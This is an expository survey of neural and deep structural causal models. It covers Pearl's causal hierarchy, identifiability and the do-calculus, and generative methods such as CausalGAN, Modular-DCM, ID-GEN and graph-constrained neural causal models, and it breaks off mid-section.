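# Neural causal models for interventional and counterfactual queries

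## Structural causal models and why data alone do not fix them

A structural causal model describes a system with one function per variable, which computes the variable from its direct causes and unobserved noise. Judea Pearl developed the formalism from the 1990s onwards. Researchers use it to answer questions about actions, such as how many patients would survive if everybody took a certain drug, and about what might have been, such as whether a patient who died untreated would have lived with the drug. In a deep structural causal model, the functions are neural networks trained on data. *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (Poinsot, Leite and colleagues, 2024) reviews these models and reports uses in healthcare and in work on fairness, where wrong answers can do serious harm.

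A trained neural causal model will return a number for almost any causal question, but another model that fits the same data equally well may return a different number. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, define their subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and add that it requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. Much of the research on deep structural causal models concerns which assumptions are enough to answer which questions.

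### What a structural causal model contains

The definition that most of this literature uses has four components, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl’s Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, set out as follows. A structural causal model (SCM) has a set V of observed variables and a set U of exogenous noise variables, which stand for everything outside the model. It has a function, or mechanism, for each observed variable:

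v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Here pa_i are the values of the variable's parents, its direct causes among the observed variables, and u_i is the noise that enters the mechanism. The last component is a probability distribution P(U) over the noise. The arrow in the formula denotes assignment, so changing a parent can change the child but not the reverse. For any draw of the noise, the functions determine every observed variable, so all the randomness in the data comes from U.

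For example, suppose a player throws two dice, U1 and U2, but sees only their sum, X = U1 + U2, and their difference, Y = U1 − U2. Neither X nor Y appears in the other's function, yet the two are strongly related. The difference is zero with probability 1/6, but if the player sees a sum of 2, it is certainly zero, because both dice must show one. If the player instead misreports the sum as 2, whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference stays at 1/6.

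The causal graph of an SCM shows the arguments of each function but not the functions themselves. It has a node for every observed variable, an arrow from each parent to its child, and a two-headed arrow between any two variables that share noise or have dependent noise terms. The graph of the dice game is a single two-headed arrow. Such an arrow marks a hidden confounder, an unobserved common cause. In medicine this might be the patient's constitution, which can influence both the treatment a doctor chooses and the chance of recovery. A model without hidden confounders has independent noise terms and is called Markovian. Bareinboim and colleagues consider this condition too strict for most real settings. Their results allow for hidden confounders but assume finitely many possible values and a graph without cycles.

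Four kinds of generative network commonly serve as mechanisms. A generative adversarial network (GAN) turns random noise into artificial samples and is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish them from real data. An autoencoder uses one network to compress each data point into a code and another to reconstruct the point from the code. A normalising flow transforms noise into data through invertible functions, so it can also recover the noise from a data point. A diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to data, and generates new samples by starting from pure noise.

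### Three kinds of question

Pearl sorted questions about an SCM into three layers. Associational questions, the lowest layer, concern what seeing one variable implies about another, as in P(y | x). Interventional questions concern what would happen if somebody set a variable from outside, written P(y | do(x)). Counterfactual questions concern what would have happened to a unit under a different action, given what did happen to it. In *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, Shpitser and Pearl (2008) described each level as requiring more detailed information than the level below.

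Answers from different layers can point in opposite directions. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have an unobserved natural resistance to a disease. Hypertension occurs in 95% of resistant patients and in no others. Doctors prescribe a drug to 90% of the patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest. With the drug, all resistant patients survive and all others die. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

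In the records of this population, 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. To answer the interventional question, we replace the doctors' prescribing rule with a constant, leave the other mechanisms and the noise distribution unchanged, and recompute survival. It would be 25% if everybody took the drug and 40% if nobody did. The drug is harmful on average, but it looks good in the records because doctors gave it mostly to people who were resistant. The counterfactual question is how many of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived with it. The answer is about 2%. No experiment can measure this directly, because patients who have already died cannot be given the drug.

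Computing a counterfactual takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. Take the model Y = 2X + U, and suppose that for one unit X = 1 and Y = 3. Abduction infers the noise U from the observation, and 3 = 2·1 + U gives U = 1. Action replaces the mechanism of X with the value of interest, here X = 0. Prediction recomputes the outcome with the same noise, so Y would have been 2·0 + 1 = 1 had X been 0. The interventional query for X = 0 has no abduction step, so its answer is the distribution of Y = U across the population, in which 1 is only one value.

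In this model the observation determines the noise exactly. More often, several noise values are compatible with what happened, and abduction gives a probability distribution over them. A patient in the drug example who died untreated may have been resistant and unlucky, or not resistant. Since only resistant patients survive the drug, the counterfactual answer of 2% is the probability that such a patient was resistant. For deep models, how easy abduction is depends on the type of network, as Poinsot and colleagues explain. A normalising flow can be inverted directly, whereas an autoencoder's encoder only approximates the noise. With a GAN, one draws noise at random and discards every draw that does not reproduce the observation.

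### Models that fit the same data and disagree

These calculations all start from the true SCM, which analysts rarely have. Instead, they usually have data and look for a model that fits it. An example with binary variables shows how this can go wrong. Let U be a fair coin with values 0 and 1.

Suppose first that X = U. In a common-cause model, Y = U as well, so the coin determines both variables and X has no effect on Y. In a copying model, Y = X. Both models produce the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) in equal proportion, so no amount of such data could favour one over the other. If we set X to 1 from outside, Y still follows the coin in the common-cause model, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 1/2. In the copying model, this probability is 1.

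An experiment would settle that disagreement, but experiments cannot distinguish all models. Let X be a second fair coin, independent of U. In a no-effect model Y = U, and in a flipping model Y = X xor U, where xor (exclusive or) gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they agree. In both models, each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time. Setting X to either value also leaves Y a fair coin in both, so a randomised trial of any size would find no effect on average. But the models disagree about a single unit with X = 0 and Y = 0. Abduction gives U = 0 in both models. Had X been 1, Y would have been 0 in the no-effect model and 1 in the flipping model.

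| Model | Mechanisms | Data | Chance of Y = 1 when X is set to 1 | Y under X = 1, for a unit with X = 0 and Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | X = U, Y = U | (0,0) and (1,1), half each | 1/2 | 0 |
| Copying | X = U, Y = X | (0,0) and (1,1), half each | 1 | 1 |
| No effect | X a separate coin, Y = U | all four pairs, a quarter each | 1/2 | 0 |
| Flipping | X a separate coin, Y = X xor U | all four pairs, a quarter each | 1/2 | 1 |

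Bareinboim and colleagues use a nearly identical construction in the example of a patient who took a treatment and died. A trial has shown that the treatment makes no difference to survival on average. Two models fit the trial perfectly but disagree about whether the treatment caused this patient's death. In one, the patient would have died anyway. In the other, the treatment caused the death, and it saves as many patients as it kills.

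We can also mix the two extremes by adding a third, independent coin that comes up 1 with probability p, and letting Y follow the flipping rule when it does and the no-effect rule otherwise. The data and the results of every intervention are the same for every p, but the counterfactual probability that Y would have been 1 is p. All these mixtures with p above zero are Markovian and have the same graph, an arrow from X to Y. Knowing the graph and that there is no hidden confounder therefore still allows this probability to take any value above zero. Restricting the form of the mechanism can determine it, for instance by assuming monotonicity, which means that raising X never lowers Y.

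### The causal hierarchy theorem

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues proved, shows that the behaviour of these examples does not depend on fair coins or symmetry. A higher layer collapses to a lower one, relative to a true model M*, if every SCM that agrees with M* on the whole lower layer also agrees with it on the whole higher layer. If the interventional layer collapsed to the associational one, passive data would be enough to determine the effects of all actions. The theorem establishes that the set of SCMs for which any such collapse occurs has measure zero.

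"Measure zero" here refers to Lebesgue measure, which extends ordinary volume to any number of dimensions. Two SCMs over the same fixed set of observed variables count as the same if they agree on every counterfactual probability. Each resulting class of SCMs corresponds to a point, a list of K numbers between 0 and 1, and the points for all the classes form a convex region of K-dimensional space. The points at which some layer collapses have zero total volume in this region, just as a line drawn across a square has no area. An SCM drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the region therefore has probability 0 of landing on such a point.

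The counterfactual layer can collapse to the interventional one, even though the set of models where this happens has measure zero. In the copying model, for example, once an experiment has shown that Y always takes the value somebody gives to X, every counterfactual about the pair follows. The theorem does not imply that such systems are rare in the world, because engineers and evolution do not draw mechanisms from smooth distributions. A working light switch is close to a copying model. The interventional layer, however, never collapses to the observational one, because for every SCM there is another that yields the same observational data but different effects of interventions.

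The proof constructs a rival model that produces the same data. If the observed variables depend on one another in any way, the rival can have a single noise variable drive them all, so that no observed variable affects any other. If they do not depend on one another, the rival can include an effect that never shows in the data. Separating the top two layers takes more care, because adding or removing an effect usually changes the outcome of some experiment. For these layers, the proof takes two noise settings under which a variable would respond differently to the same intervention, and swaps the two responses with a small probability. In the drug example, shifting a probability of 0.005 away from each of two noise settings leaves every observational and interventional probability unchanged. However, the probability that a patient would live both with hypertension induced and with hypertension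 prevented changes by 0.005.

Collapse requires the lower layer to answer every question in the higher one, so without collapse some questions stay open, but others may well have answers. The theorem also applies only to inference from data alone. Bareinboim and colleagues explicitly warn against reading it as a general impossibility result, since suitable assumptions can bridge the layers. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related result that does not use the notion of volume. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of SCMs, meaning a set made up of countably many pieces, none of them dense in any region.

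### Why a more expressive network does not help

Neural networks are universal approximators, meaning that with enough units they can match any function (within broad limits) as closely as one likes. Even so, a large enough network trained on enough data from an SCM need not end up as that SCM, as *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed. The result concerns neural causal models (NCMs), a class of SCMs with feedforward networks as mechanisms and uniformly distributed noise. Corollary 1 of the paper is a neural version of the hierarchy theorem. For NCMs, a layer collapses to a lower one, relative to a true SCM M*, if every NCM that matches M* on the lower layer also matches it on the higher one. The set of true SCMs for which this happens again has measure zero.

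The corollary implies that for almost every true system, at least one network reproduces the lower layer perfectly but is wrong somewhere above it. The measure is over true systems, not network weights, so the corollary does not imply that a trained network will be wrong with probability 1. However, training on the lower layer alone gives no reason to expect a better network.

The theorem carries over to networks because of universal approximation. Every NCM is an SCM, so if all SCMs that match the data give the same answer to the causal question, all matching NCMs do too. Conversely, suppose some SCM matches the data but gives the wrong answer. Xia and colleagues had already proved that for any SCM there is an NCM with exactly the same observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions, so some NCM also matches the data and gives the wrong answer. A less expressive class of networks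 might exclude that NCM, but it might just as well exclude the true model.

An example in the same paper puts numbers on this. The question is what a diet high in vegetables does to blood pressure, and the data record only whether each person follows the diet and whether their blood pressure is high. In the true model, which includes a hidden confounder, putting everybody on the diet would leave 46.9% with high blood pressure. Xia and colleagues built four NCMs that reproduce the observational distribution exactly:

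- A network without any hidden confounder gives 37.5%, the same as the rate among people who already follow the diet.
- A network with the causal direction reversed, so that blood pressure influences diet, gives 51.6%, the rate in the whole population.
- Two networks with a shared source of noise, built to push the answer as high and as low as the data permit, give 64.8% and 21.1%.

Depending on the network, a researcher would conclude that vegetables lower blood pressure, raise it or have no effect on it. None of the four figures is correct. All four networks have the same likelihood on any sample, so neither more data nor longer training on the same objective can distinguish them.

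### Identifiability and the do-calculus

Assumptions can make a query answerable by restricting the possible models to ones that agree on it. A query is identifiable if every model compatible with the data and the assumptions gives the same answer to it. For an effect P(y | do(x)) and a causal graph G, this means that any two SCMs with graph G and the same observational distribution (one that gives every combination of values a positive probability) also have the same P(y | do(x)). This does not require recovering the true mechanisms. Bareinboim (2025) describes the procedure as an engine that takes a query, a model that encodes assumptions, and data, and returns whether the query can be computed from the assumptions and data.

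In the Markovian case the graph is enough for every interventional query. The joint distribution is a product of terms P(v_i | pa_i), one for each variable given its parents. To intervene, one deletes the terms that belong to the variables one sets:

P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(v_i | pa_i), over all V_i not in X, with X held at x

Every factor on the right comes from observational data. The formula applies to the copying model, where it gives P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. It does not apply to the common-cause model, because X and Y share noise in that model. Knowing which of the two graphs is right would therefore be enough to determine P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)).

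When there are hidden confounders, even the correct graph and the observational distribution may not be enough to determine the effect of an intervention. Bareinboim and colleagues give two SCMs in which X affects Y and a hidden confounder affects both. The SCMs have the same graph and the same observational distribution, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other.

Many graphs with hidden confounders still allow a causal effect to be computed from observational data, and Pearl's do-calculus can find the formula. It consists of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain a do. The first lets an analyst add or drop an observation, the second exchange an intervention for an observation, and the third add or drop an intervention. Each rule applies only when certain variables are separated in the graph after certain arrows are removed. If repeated rewriting eliminates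 every do, the result is a formula in observational probabilities. The calculus is complete, so if no sequence of rewritings succeeds, the effect is not identifiable from the graph.

Rewriting succeeds in the drug example. Resistance is hidden, but it influences the prescription only through hypertension, which doctors record. The rules therefore allow the back-door adjustment, which computes survival among treated patients separately for those with and without hypertension, then weights the two figures by each group's share of the whole population. People with hypertension make up 23.75% of the population, and all of them who are treated survive. Among the other 76.25%, 1.6% of those treated survive. The weighted average is 25%, which is the true survival rate if everybody were treated, compared with a raw survival rate of 74% among treated patients.

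The diet study needs a less obvious formula. With only diet and blood pressure on record, the effect is not identifiable, which is why the NCMs could range from 21.1% to 64.8%. Xia and colleagues then add a measurement of sodium intake (s), and assume that diet (d) affects blood pressure (b) only through sodium and that no hidden confounder touches sodium. The do-calculus now yields the front-door formula:

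P(b | do(d)) = Σ_s P(s | d) Σ_d′ P(b | s, d′) P(d′)

A quarter of the people on the diet have a high sodium intake. The inner sum gives a 75% rate of high blood pressure for high sodium and 37.5% for low sodium. The answer is 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.375, or 46.9%, which is correct even though the confounder is unobserved. However, the formula's correctness depends on the arrows missing from the graph. If diet also affected blood pressure through, say, body weight, the formula would give an equally precise number, but it would generally be wrong.

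### Whether ordinary probability is enough

Researchers disagree about whether these problems need a special language. Pearl has long held that causal questions cannot be answered in the vocabulary of statistics, while the statistician Andrew Gelman finds it baffling that Pearl and his colleagues wrap statistical problems in a causal structure. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025) argue in *Position* that standard probabilistic modelling is sufficient for any causal question, provided one writes down "the probability of everything". They would still keep the do-operator and the do-calculus as convenient shorthand.

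Their main example concerns aspirin. Headache severity Z influences both the dose T that people take and the duration Y of the headache:

T = Z^a · ε_T and Y = (Z^b / T^c) · ε_Y

All the variables are positive and log-normally distributed, and c is the strength of the drug. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, so a regression of duration on dose can show longer headaches at higher doses even when aspirin works. If c = 0, aspirin does nothing, but the expected duration still rises with the dose.

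Mlodozeniec and colleagues avoid the error by modelling two worlds, the one that produced the data and a hypothetical one in which somebody assigns the dose. The second has its own variables Z*, T* and Y*, but both worlds share the same unknown parameters. They then use ordinary probability theory, without the do-operator, to derive the expected duration under an assigned dose t*. It is proportional to (t*)^(−c), so when c = 1, doubling the dose halves the expected duration of the headache.

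The paper does assume that severity has the same distribution in both worlds, that duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both, and that the assigned dose is independent of severity. A causal graph with an intervention on T expresses these same assumptions, and the data cannot confirm them because they come only from the observed world. The paper acknowledges that significant modelling assumptions are necessary and that the method is valid as long as they are correct. Its argument is persuasive as a point about notation, but it does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, which concerns what follows from lower-layer data without such assumptions, in whatever language they are stated.

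In the coin models, the assumptions are too weak for observations to determine the effect of setting X. Suppose a Bayesian analyst gives prior probability w to the common-cause model and 1 − w to the copying model. Every observation is equally likely under both, so the posterior probabilities are still w and 1 − w after a million observations. The analyst's estimate of P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) therefore stays at w/2 + (1 − w) = 1 − w/2, however much data arrives.

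## CausalGAN and its successors: sampling interventions with adversarial networks

The do-calculus expresses the effects of interventions as formulas in observational probabilities. With a few yes/no variables, an analyst can estimate those probabilities from a table of counts. This does not work for photographs and x-rays, because almost every image occurs only once. A generative adversarial network produces new samples without computing any probabilities, so it is a natural candidate for causal questions about images. CausalGAN, published in 2017, extended these networks to sample from interventional distributions as well as observational ones.

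### Adversarial training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced adversarial training in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. A generator G turns random noise z into an artificial sample G(z). A discriminator D receives a sample x, real or artificial, and outputs the probability that it is real. The paper compares the two networks to counterfeiters and police, each of whom improves because the other does. Both networks train on one objective, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

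min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average runs over real data and the second over noise. Training alternates between small updates to the two networks.

Let p be the distribution of the real data and q that of the generator's output. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). With that discriminator, the objective equals −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when p = q. The best generator therefore reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the best discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

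This proof concerns arbitrary distributions, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee does not extend to actual networks. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator maps too many noise values to the same output and loses the variety of the data.

### One generator per variable

An ordinary GAN computes all its outputs from the same noise vector. Interpreted as a causal model, it has a hidden variable that causes every observed variable, and no observed variable affects any other. The proof of the causal hierarchy theorem uses alternative models of this kind, which fit the observed data but predict the wrong effects of interventions.

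Kocaoglu, Snyder and colleagues (2017), in *CausalGAN*, instead give each variable its own network and connect the networks along a known causal graph. For the graph X → Z ← Y, the generator consists of three parts with independent noise:

X = G_X(N_X), Y = G_Y(N_Y), Z = G_Z(X, Y, N_Z)

The discriminator still receives only complete samples (X, Y, Z), so the training data are purely observational. To intervene on X, one overwrites the output of G_X with the chosen value and runs the other networks as before.

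The interventional samples are correct if the graph is right, there are no hidden confounders and the generator matches the observational distribution. Under these conditions, the product formula for Markovian models gives every interventional distribution from the graph and the data alone. Kocaoglu and colleagues point out that many sets of functions and noise distributions produce the same data and training finds one of them.

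How the generator's parts are connected matters more for interventions than for fitting the data. In tests on synthetic data with three variables, an unstructured three-layer network fitted the data best for two of the three graphs tested. But such a network provides no way to intervene on a variable, because none of its outputs feeds into another.

### The controller, the labeler and the anti-labeler

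The paper's main application is generating images of faces with labels such as "male" and "smiling". Training a generator for labels and images together worked poorly, so Kocaoglu and colleagues trained in two stages. They first trained a "causal controller", a set of small networks connected according to the causal graph of the labels. Standard GAN training handles discrete data such as labels badly, so they used a Wasserstein GAN for the controller. They then froze the controller and trained a second generator, which takes the labels and fresh noise and outputs an image.

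This image generator trains alongside three other networks. A discriminator separates real images from generated ones, as usual. A labeler learns to predict labels from real images, and the generator's loss falls when the labeler's predictions for generated images match the labels that the controller supplied. An anti-labeler learns to predict the labels of generated images, and the generator's loss falls when those predictions are wrong.

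The anti-labeler is meant to prevent a particular kind of mode collapse. With the labeler alone, the generator can do well by producing only the images that are easiest to label, such as the same face with glasses every time the label is "eyeglasses". An anti-labeler would quickly learn to recognise that face, which would raise the generator's loss.

For a single binary label, the theorem states that the generator reaches its global optimum if and only if it samples from the true distribution of images given the label. Let ρ be the share of images with label 1, and let p₁, p₀, q₁ and q₀ be the real and generated image distributions for each label value. When the other three networks are optimal, the generator's loss reduces to

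−1 + KL(p ‖ (p + q)/2) + ρ KL(q₁ ‖ p₁) + (1 − ρ) KL(q₀ ‖ p₀)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two arguments are equal. The loss therefore has its minimum of −1 exactly when q₁ = p₁ and q₀ = p₀. A corollary is that the controller and the image generator together sample correctly from every interventional distribution over labels and image. This holds when the label graph is correct and has no hidden confounders, every combination of labels has positive probability, and all the labels cause the image but the image causes none of them.

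This theory explains the design, but it does not strictly cover the networks used in the experiments, which depart from it in several ways. The proof needs a labeler with an output for each of the 2^d combinations of d labels, or 512 for the nine labels in the experiments. Kocaoglu and colleagues instead use one output per label, which they show is enough if the image fully determines its labels. They also phase out the anti-labeler early, with a time constant of about one pass through the data, because its term works against the labeler's later in training.

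### Moustaches in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with yes/no labels. About 42% of the faces are labeled "male" and about 4% "mustache", and no woman in the data has a mustache. The label graph contains the arrow Male → Mustache.

Conditioning on Mustache = 1 means keeping only those samples in which the controller happened to produce a moustache. All of them show men, since P(Male = 1 | Mustache = 1) is about 1. Intervening means overwriting the moustache label with 1 after the controller has drawn the sex. A moustache does not cause anybody's sex, so

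P(Male = 1 | do(Mustache = 1)) = P(Male = 1) = 0.42

and more than half of the faces should be women with moustaches. The sample images do show men and women with moustaches, although the generator never saw a woman with one during training. Other labels behave in the same way. Among faces with a slightly open mouth, 76% are smiling, but opening everybody's mouth by intervention leaves the share of smiles at 48%, because in the graph smiling opens the mouth and not the reverse.

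The figure of 0.42 follows from the graph, but nothing in the data determines how the women with moustaches should look, because that combination has probability zero in CelebA. This violates the positivity condition, so the theorem doesn't constrain the images the generator produces for it. Kocaoglu and colleagues note this in a footnote and report that the model extrapolates to such faces if they do not train it for very long. Their evidence is a few rows of images, and they concede that ten images may be too few to show the smaller effects.

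The answer also depends entirely on the direction of the arrows, which cannot be checked from the data. CausalGAN tested two controllers, one trained on a graph with an arrow between every pair of labels and the other on the same graph with every arrow reversed. Both matched the label distribution almost perfectly. But in a model with Mustache → Male, setting Mustache = 1 would produce only men, just as conditioning on Mustache = 1 does.

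### Interventions without abduction

A counterfactual about a particular photograph, such as how this man would look without his moustache, starts with abduction, which means inferring the noise that produced the image. CausalGAN has no encoder to do this, and its generator need not be invertible. That leaves rejection sampling (drawing noise until the output matches), but with thousands of continuous pixel values, an exact match will practically never occur. Poinsot and colleagues found that only one adversarial method in their survey, the GAN-trained neural causal model, included this rejection procedure.

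An encoder alone would not determine the answers to counterfactual queries, because a generator wired as X → Y could converge to either of two models that disagree only about counterfactuals, as with the no-effect and flipping coins. CausalGAN's guarantee covers only interventional queries.

Interventional samples are enough for one practical use, producing fair synthetic data. CFGAN (2019) has two generators, one for the original causal model and one for the model after an intervention on a sensitive attribute such as sex. It also has two discriminators, one for realism and one for fairness. *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness* (2023), which proposes a competing method, criticises CFGAN for unstable training and for having no identifiability guarantee. *DECAF* (van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, 2021) trains a generator that produces each column of a table from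 its causal parents, then cuts the arrows that carry unfair influence before generating new data. Which arrows are cut depends on the definition of fairness. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) notes that van Breugel and colleagues expected cutting arrows to work with other kinds of generator but never tested it. CFGAN and DECAF both assume that there are no hidden confounders.

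### Hidden confounders and modular training

Kocaoglu and colleagues acknowledge that an unobserved variable may well affect two labels, but they don't address the problem. Rahman and Kocaoglu (2024) address it in *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference*. Their method, Modular-DCM (first called WhatIfGAN), also has one network per variable, but two networks receive the same noise whenever the graph has a two-headed arrow between their variables. If such a model has the right graph and matches the observational distribution, it answers every identifiable interventional query correctly, by the definition of identifiability.

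Fitting the model is harder because a single discriminator must evaluate images and binary variables together, and all the networks must be trained at once. Rahman and Kocaoglu therefore work out which networks can be trained separately.

The networks for variables that share a hidden confounder have to be trained together. Suppose X and Y share noise, and the network for Y is trained first to match P(y | x). That task doesn't reward the network for using the shared noise in a way that fits X, so the network may ignore the noise, and training the network for X later cannot restore the dependence. The smallest unit of training is therefore a c-component, a maximal set of variables connected through two-headed arrows. A variable with no such arrow forms a component by itself, and a pretrained generator can serve as its network.

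The joint distribution factorises into one term per component, P(c | do(pa(c))), where pa(c) are the component's parents. These terms are interventional, but the data are observational. If the do-calculus rule for exchanging an intervention for an observation applies, conditional observational data can replace experimental data. If it doesn't, the algorithm adds ancestors of the component to the distribution it has to match until the rule holds. The networks for those ancestors must be trained first, which determines the training order. If two components each require the other to be trained first, the algorithm trains them together.

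In the front-door graph X → Z → Y, with a hidden confounder between X and Y, the components are {Z} and {X, Y}. The network for Z trains first, on P(z | x), which equals P(z | do(x)). But P(x, y | z) does not equal P(x, y | do(z)), because X influences Z, so observing Z gives information about X that setting Z does not. The networks for X and Y therefore train on the joint distribution of all three variables, with Z's network frozen.

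The theorem for the whole procedure requires a known graph, confounders that each affect exactly two variables, a strictly positive data distribution, and networks that learn their targets correctly.

One experiment uses the front-door graph, in which a digit D, 0 or 1, determines a handwritten image, the image determines an attribute A, and a hidden variable affects both D and A. The table shows the results after 300 epochs. The first three columns give the total variation distance from the true distribution, which is zero for a perfect match. The last gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a measure of image quality where lower is better.

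| Method | P(D, A) | P(A \| do(D = 0)) | P(A \| do(D = 1)) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural causal model, all networks trained jointly | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 59.59 |
| Joint training on compressed images | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 80.65 |
| Modular training | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 27.20 |

The jointly trained neural causal model produced decent images that did not follow the intervention. When the experimenters set D to 0 and 1 equally often, a classifier labeled 81% of the model's images as ones. The modular method used a pretrained image generator, but the generator alone does not explain the difference. When Rahman and Kocaoglu gave the neural causal model a pretrained generator and then trained everything jointly, its FID rose from 26.60 to 192.27. Freezing the image network protected it from a loss that mixed images with yes/no variables. The theorem requires matching the full joint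 distribution, but even the modular method only matched a version in which an encoder had compressed the images, because the full loss converged badly.

The number of networks that must train together depends on the number of hidden confounders. On random graphs with 50 variables and about a third as many confounders, the largest such group averaged around 20 networks, whereas joint training updates all 50.

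Rahman and Kocaoglu used interventional samples to reduce bias in a classifier that detects glasses in celebrity photographs. Men wear glasses more often than women in the training photographs, so a classifier can rely on sex instead of the glasses themselves. The original classifier detected glasses on only 81% of the women who wore them. Rahman and Kocaoglu used a pretrained face generator to produce 10,000 faces under do(Sex), so that sex and glasses are independent in these images. A classifier trained on both the original and generated images detected glasses on 90.1% of the same women. A classifier trained only on the generated images detected them on just 67% of all faces with glasses, because the generator produced less variety in sunglasses than the real photographs contain.

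Modular-DCM can condition on observed values only through rejection sampling, which is practical for a few discrete variables but not for images.

### Chaining conditional generators

In *Conditional Generative Models are Sufficient to Sample from Any Causal Effect Estimand*, Rahman, Jordan and Kocaoglu (2024) start from a single query and train only the generators that its formula requires, instead of modeling the whole system. Their algorithm, ID-GEN, needs no shared noise or adversarial training. It can use any generator that samples one variable given others, including a diffusion model.

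Their introductory example is a front-door problem. A doctor makes a diagnosis S from an x-ray X and writes a report R from the diagnosis alone. The hospital's location, which the data do not record, affects both the look of the x-rays and the style of the reports. The effect of the x-ray on the report is

P(r | do(x)) = Σ_s P(s | x) Σ_x′ P(x′) P(r | x′, s)

This is the formula that solved the diet problem, but here the inner sum runs over all possible x-rays, which no computer could carry out. Sampling makes the sum unnecessary:

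1. Fix the x-ray x and draw a diagnosis s from a generator trained on P(s | x).
2. Draw a second x-ray x′ at random, independently of x.
3. Draw a report from a generator trained on P(r | x′, s), and discard x′.

The resulting reports follow P(r | do(x)), because sampling a variable and then ignoring it has the same effect as summing over it.

For other graphs, ID-GEN follows the identification algorithm of Shpitser and Pearl, which breaks a query into smaller ones until each can be computed from ordinary conditional probabilities. It drops variables that cannot influence the outcome, splits the rest into c-components, and replaces an intervention with conditioning wherever no hidden confounder connects the intervened variables to the outcome. If the query is not identifiable, it returns a failure.

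Replacing every probability in this procedure with a generator does not work directly, because the generators can depend on each other in a circle. In one of the paper's examples, sampling W₂ requires a value of W₁, but W₁ belongs to the component {W₁, Y}, whose term takes W₂ as an input. ID-GEN avoids this problem by postponing all sampling until it has trained a separate generator for each variable to handle every possible input, and connected the generators. The finished network can then sample in causal order, first W₁, then W₂, then Y.

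Some queries require an intermediate dataset. In the "napkin" graph, W₁ → W₂ → X → Y, one hidden confounder affects W₁ and X, and another affects W₁ and Y. The formula for P(y | do(x)) is a ratio of two sums, and no chain of generators trained on the original data can sample from it directly. ID-GEN first trains a generator for X and Y given W₁ and W₂, and uses it to create artificial data in which W₂ is independent of W₁, as if an experimenter had set W₂. It then trains a second generator on these data, for Y given X and W₂, and samples from it to answer the query. Any error in the first generator carries over into the second generator's training data.

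Rahman and colleagues prove that the algorithm can sample from every identifiable effect P(y | do(x)) and every identifiable conditional effect P(y | do(x), z). For conditional effects, it generates interventional samples and trains one more generator on them, so it doesn't need rejection sampling. The assumptions are the same as for modular training.

One test of ID-GEN used the napkin graph with coloured handwritten digits, where W₁, X and Y are images. Y takes its digit from X, but its colour comes from a hidden variable that also colours W₁. Intervening to set X to a red digit should therefore leave all six colours of Y equally likely, at 17% each. A diffusion model of P(y | x) produced 45% green and 2% magenta. Its absolute errors over the six colours added up to 0.54, compared with 0.58 for a diffusion-based causal model that ignores hidden confounders and 0.25 for ID-GEN. The jointly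 trained neural causal model blended colours within a digit, so the experimenters could not score it. ID-GEN still produced 24% green and 11% magenta. Its formula is exact, so the remaining error must come from the trained generators or the limited number of samples.

Since any conditional generator can be part of the network, the method can also be used to audit existing generators. Rahman and colleagues inserted two pretrained systems that turn photographs of men into photographs of women, and measured which other attributes changed under do(Male = 0). One system, EGSDE, added lipstick to 82% of the images, which might count as part of the task, but it also made 25% of the images look young. It may have picked up this correlation from the training photographs, in which women tend to be younger than men. The other system, StarGAN, added no attribute to more than about 30% of the images.

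ID-GEN is easier to train than Modular-DCM but less general. A trained Modular-DCM answers all identifiable interventional queries, whereas ID-GEN may need new generators for a substantially different query. The network ID-GEN builds is also not an SCM of the system. In the x-ray example, the report depends on a random second x-ray that played no part in the real patient's history, so abduction has no noise to recover.

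When a query is not identifiable, ID-GEN returns no answer, but Modular-DCM still generates samples, without a warning in the output. *Uncertainty-Aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains deep causal models of the same kind to find the largest and smallest effects consistent with the data.

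## Neural causal models: GAN-trained stand-ins for the unknown causal model

ID-GEN uses a symbolic algorithm to check whether a query is identifiable. In 2021, Xia and colleagues proposed a different check: train two networks that both fit the data, push their answers to the query as far apart as possible, and accept the result only if the answers still match. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* (Xia, Pan and Bareinboim, 2022) extended this from interventional to counterfactual queries, and from observational data to any mixture of observations and experiments. In both papers, the network is a proxy model that an analyst queries in place of the true SCM, although the network's mechanisms and noise may be very different from the real ones.

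### Building a network from a graph

A graph-constrained neural causal model (NCM) has one feedforward network per observed variable. Its noise variables are all uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and there is one for every maximal group of variables in which a two-headed arrow joins each pair. Every network in the group receives that noise variable, along with the values of its own parents:

v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_C for every group C that contains V_i)

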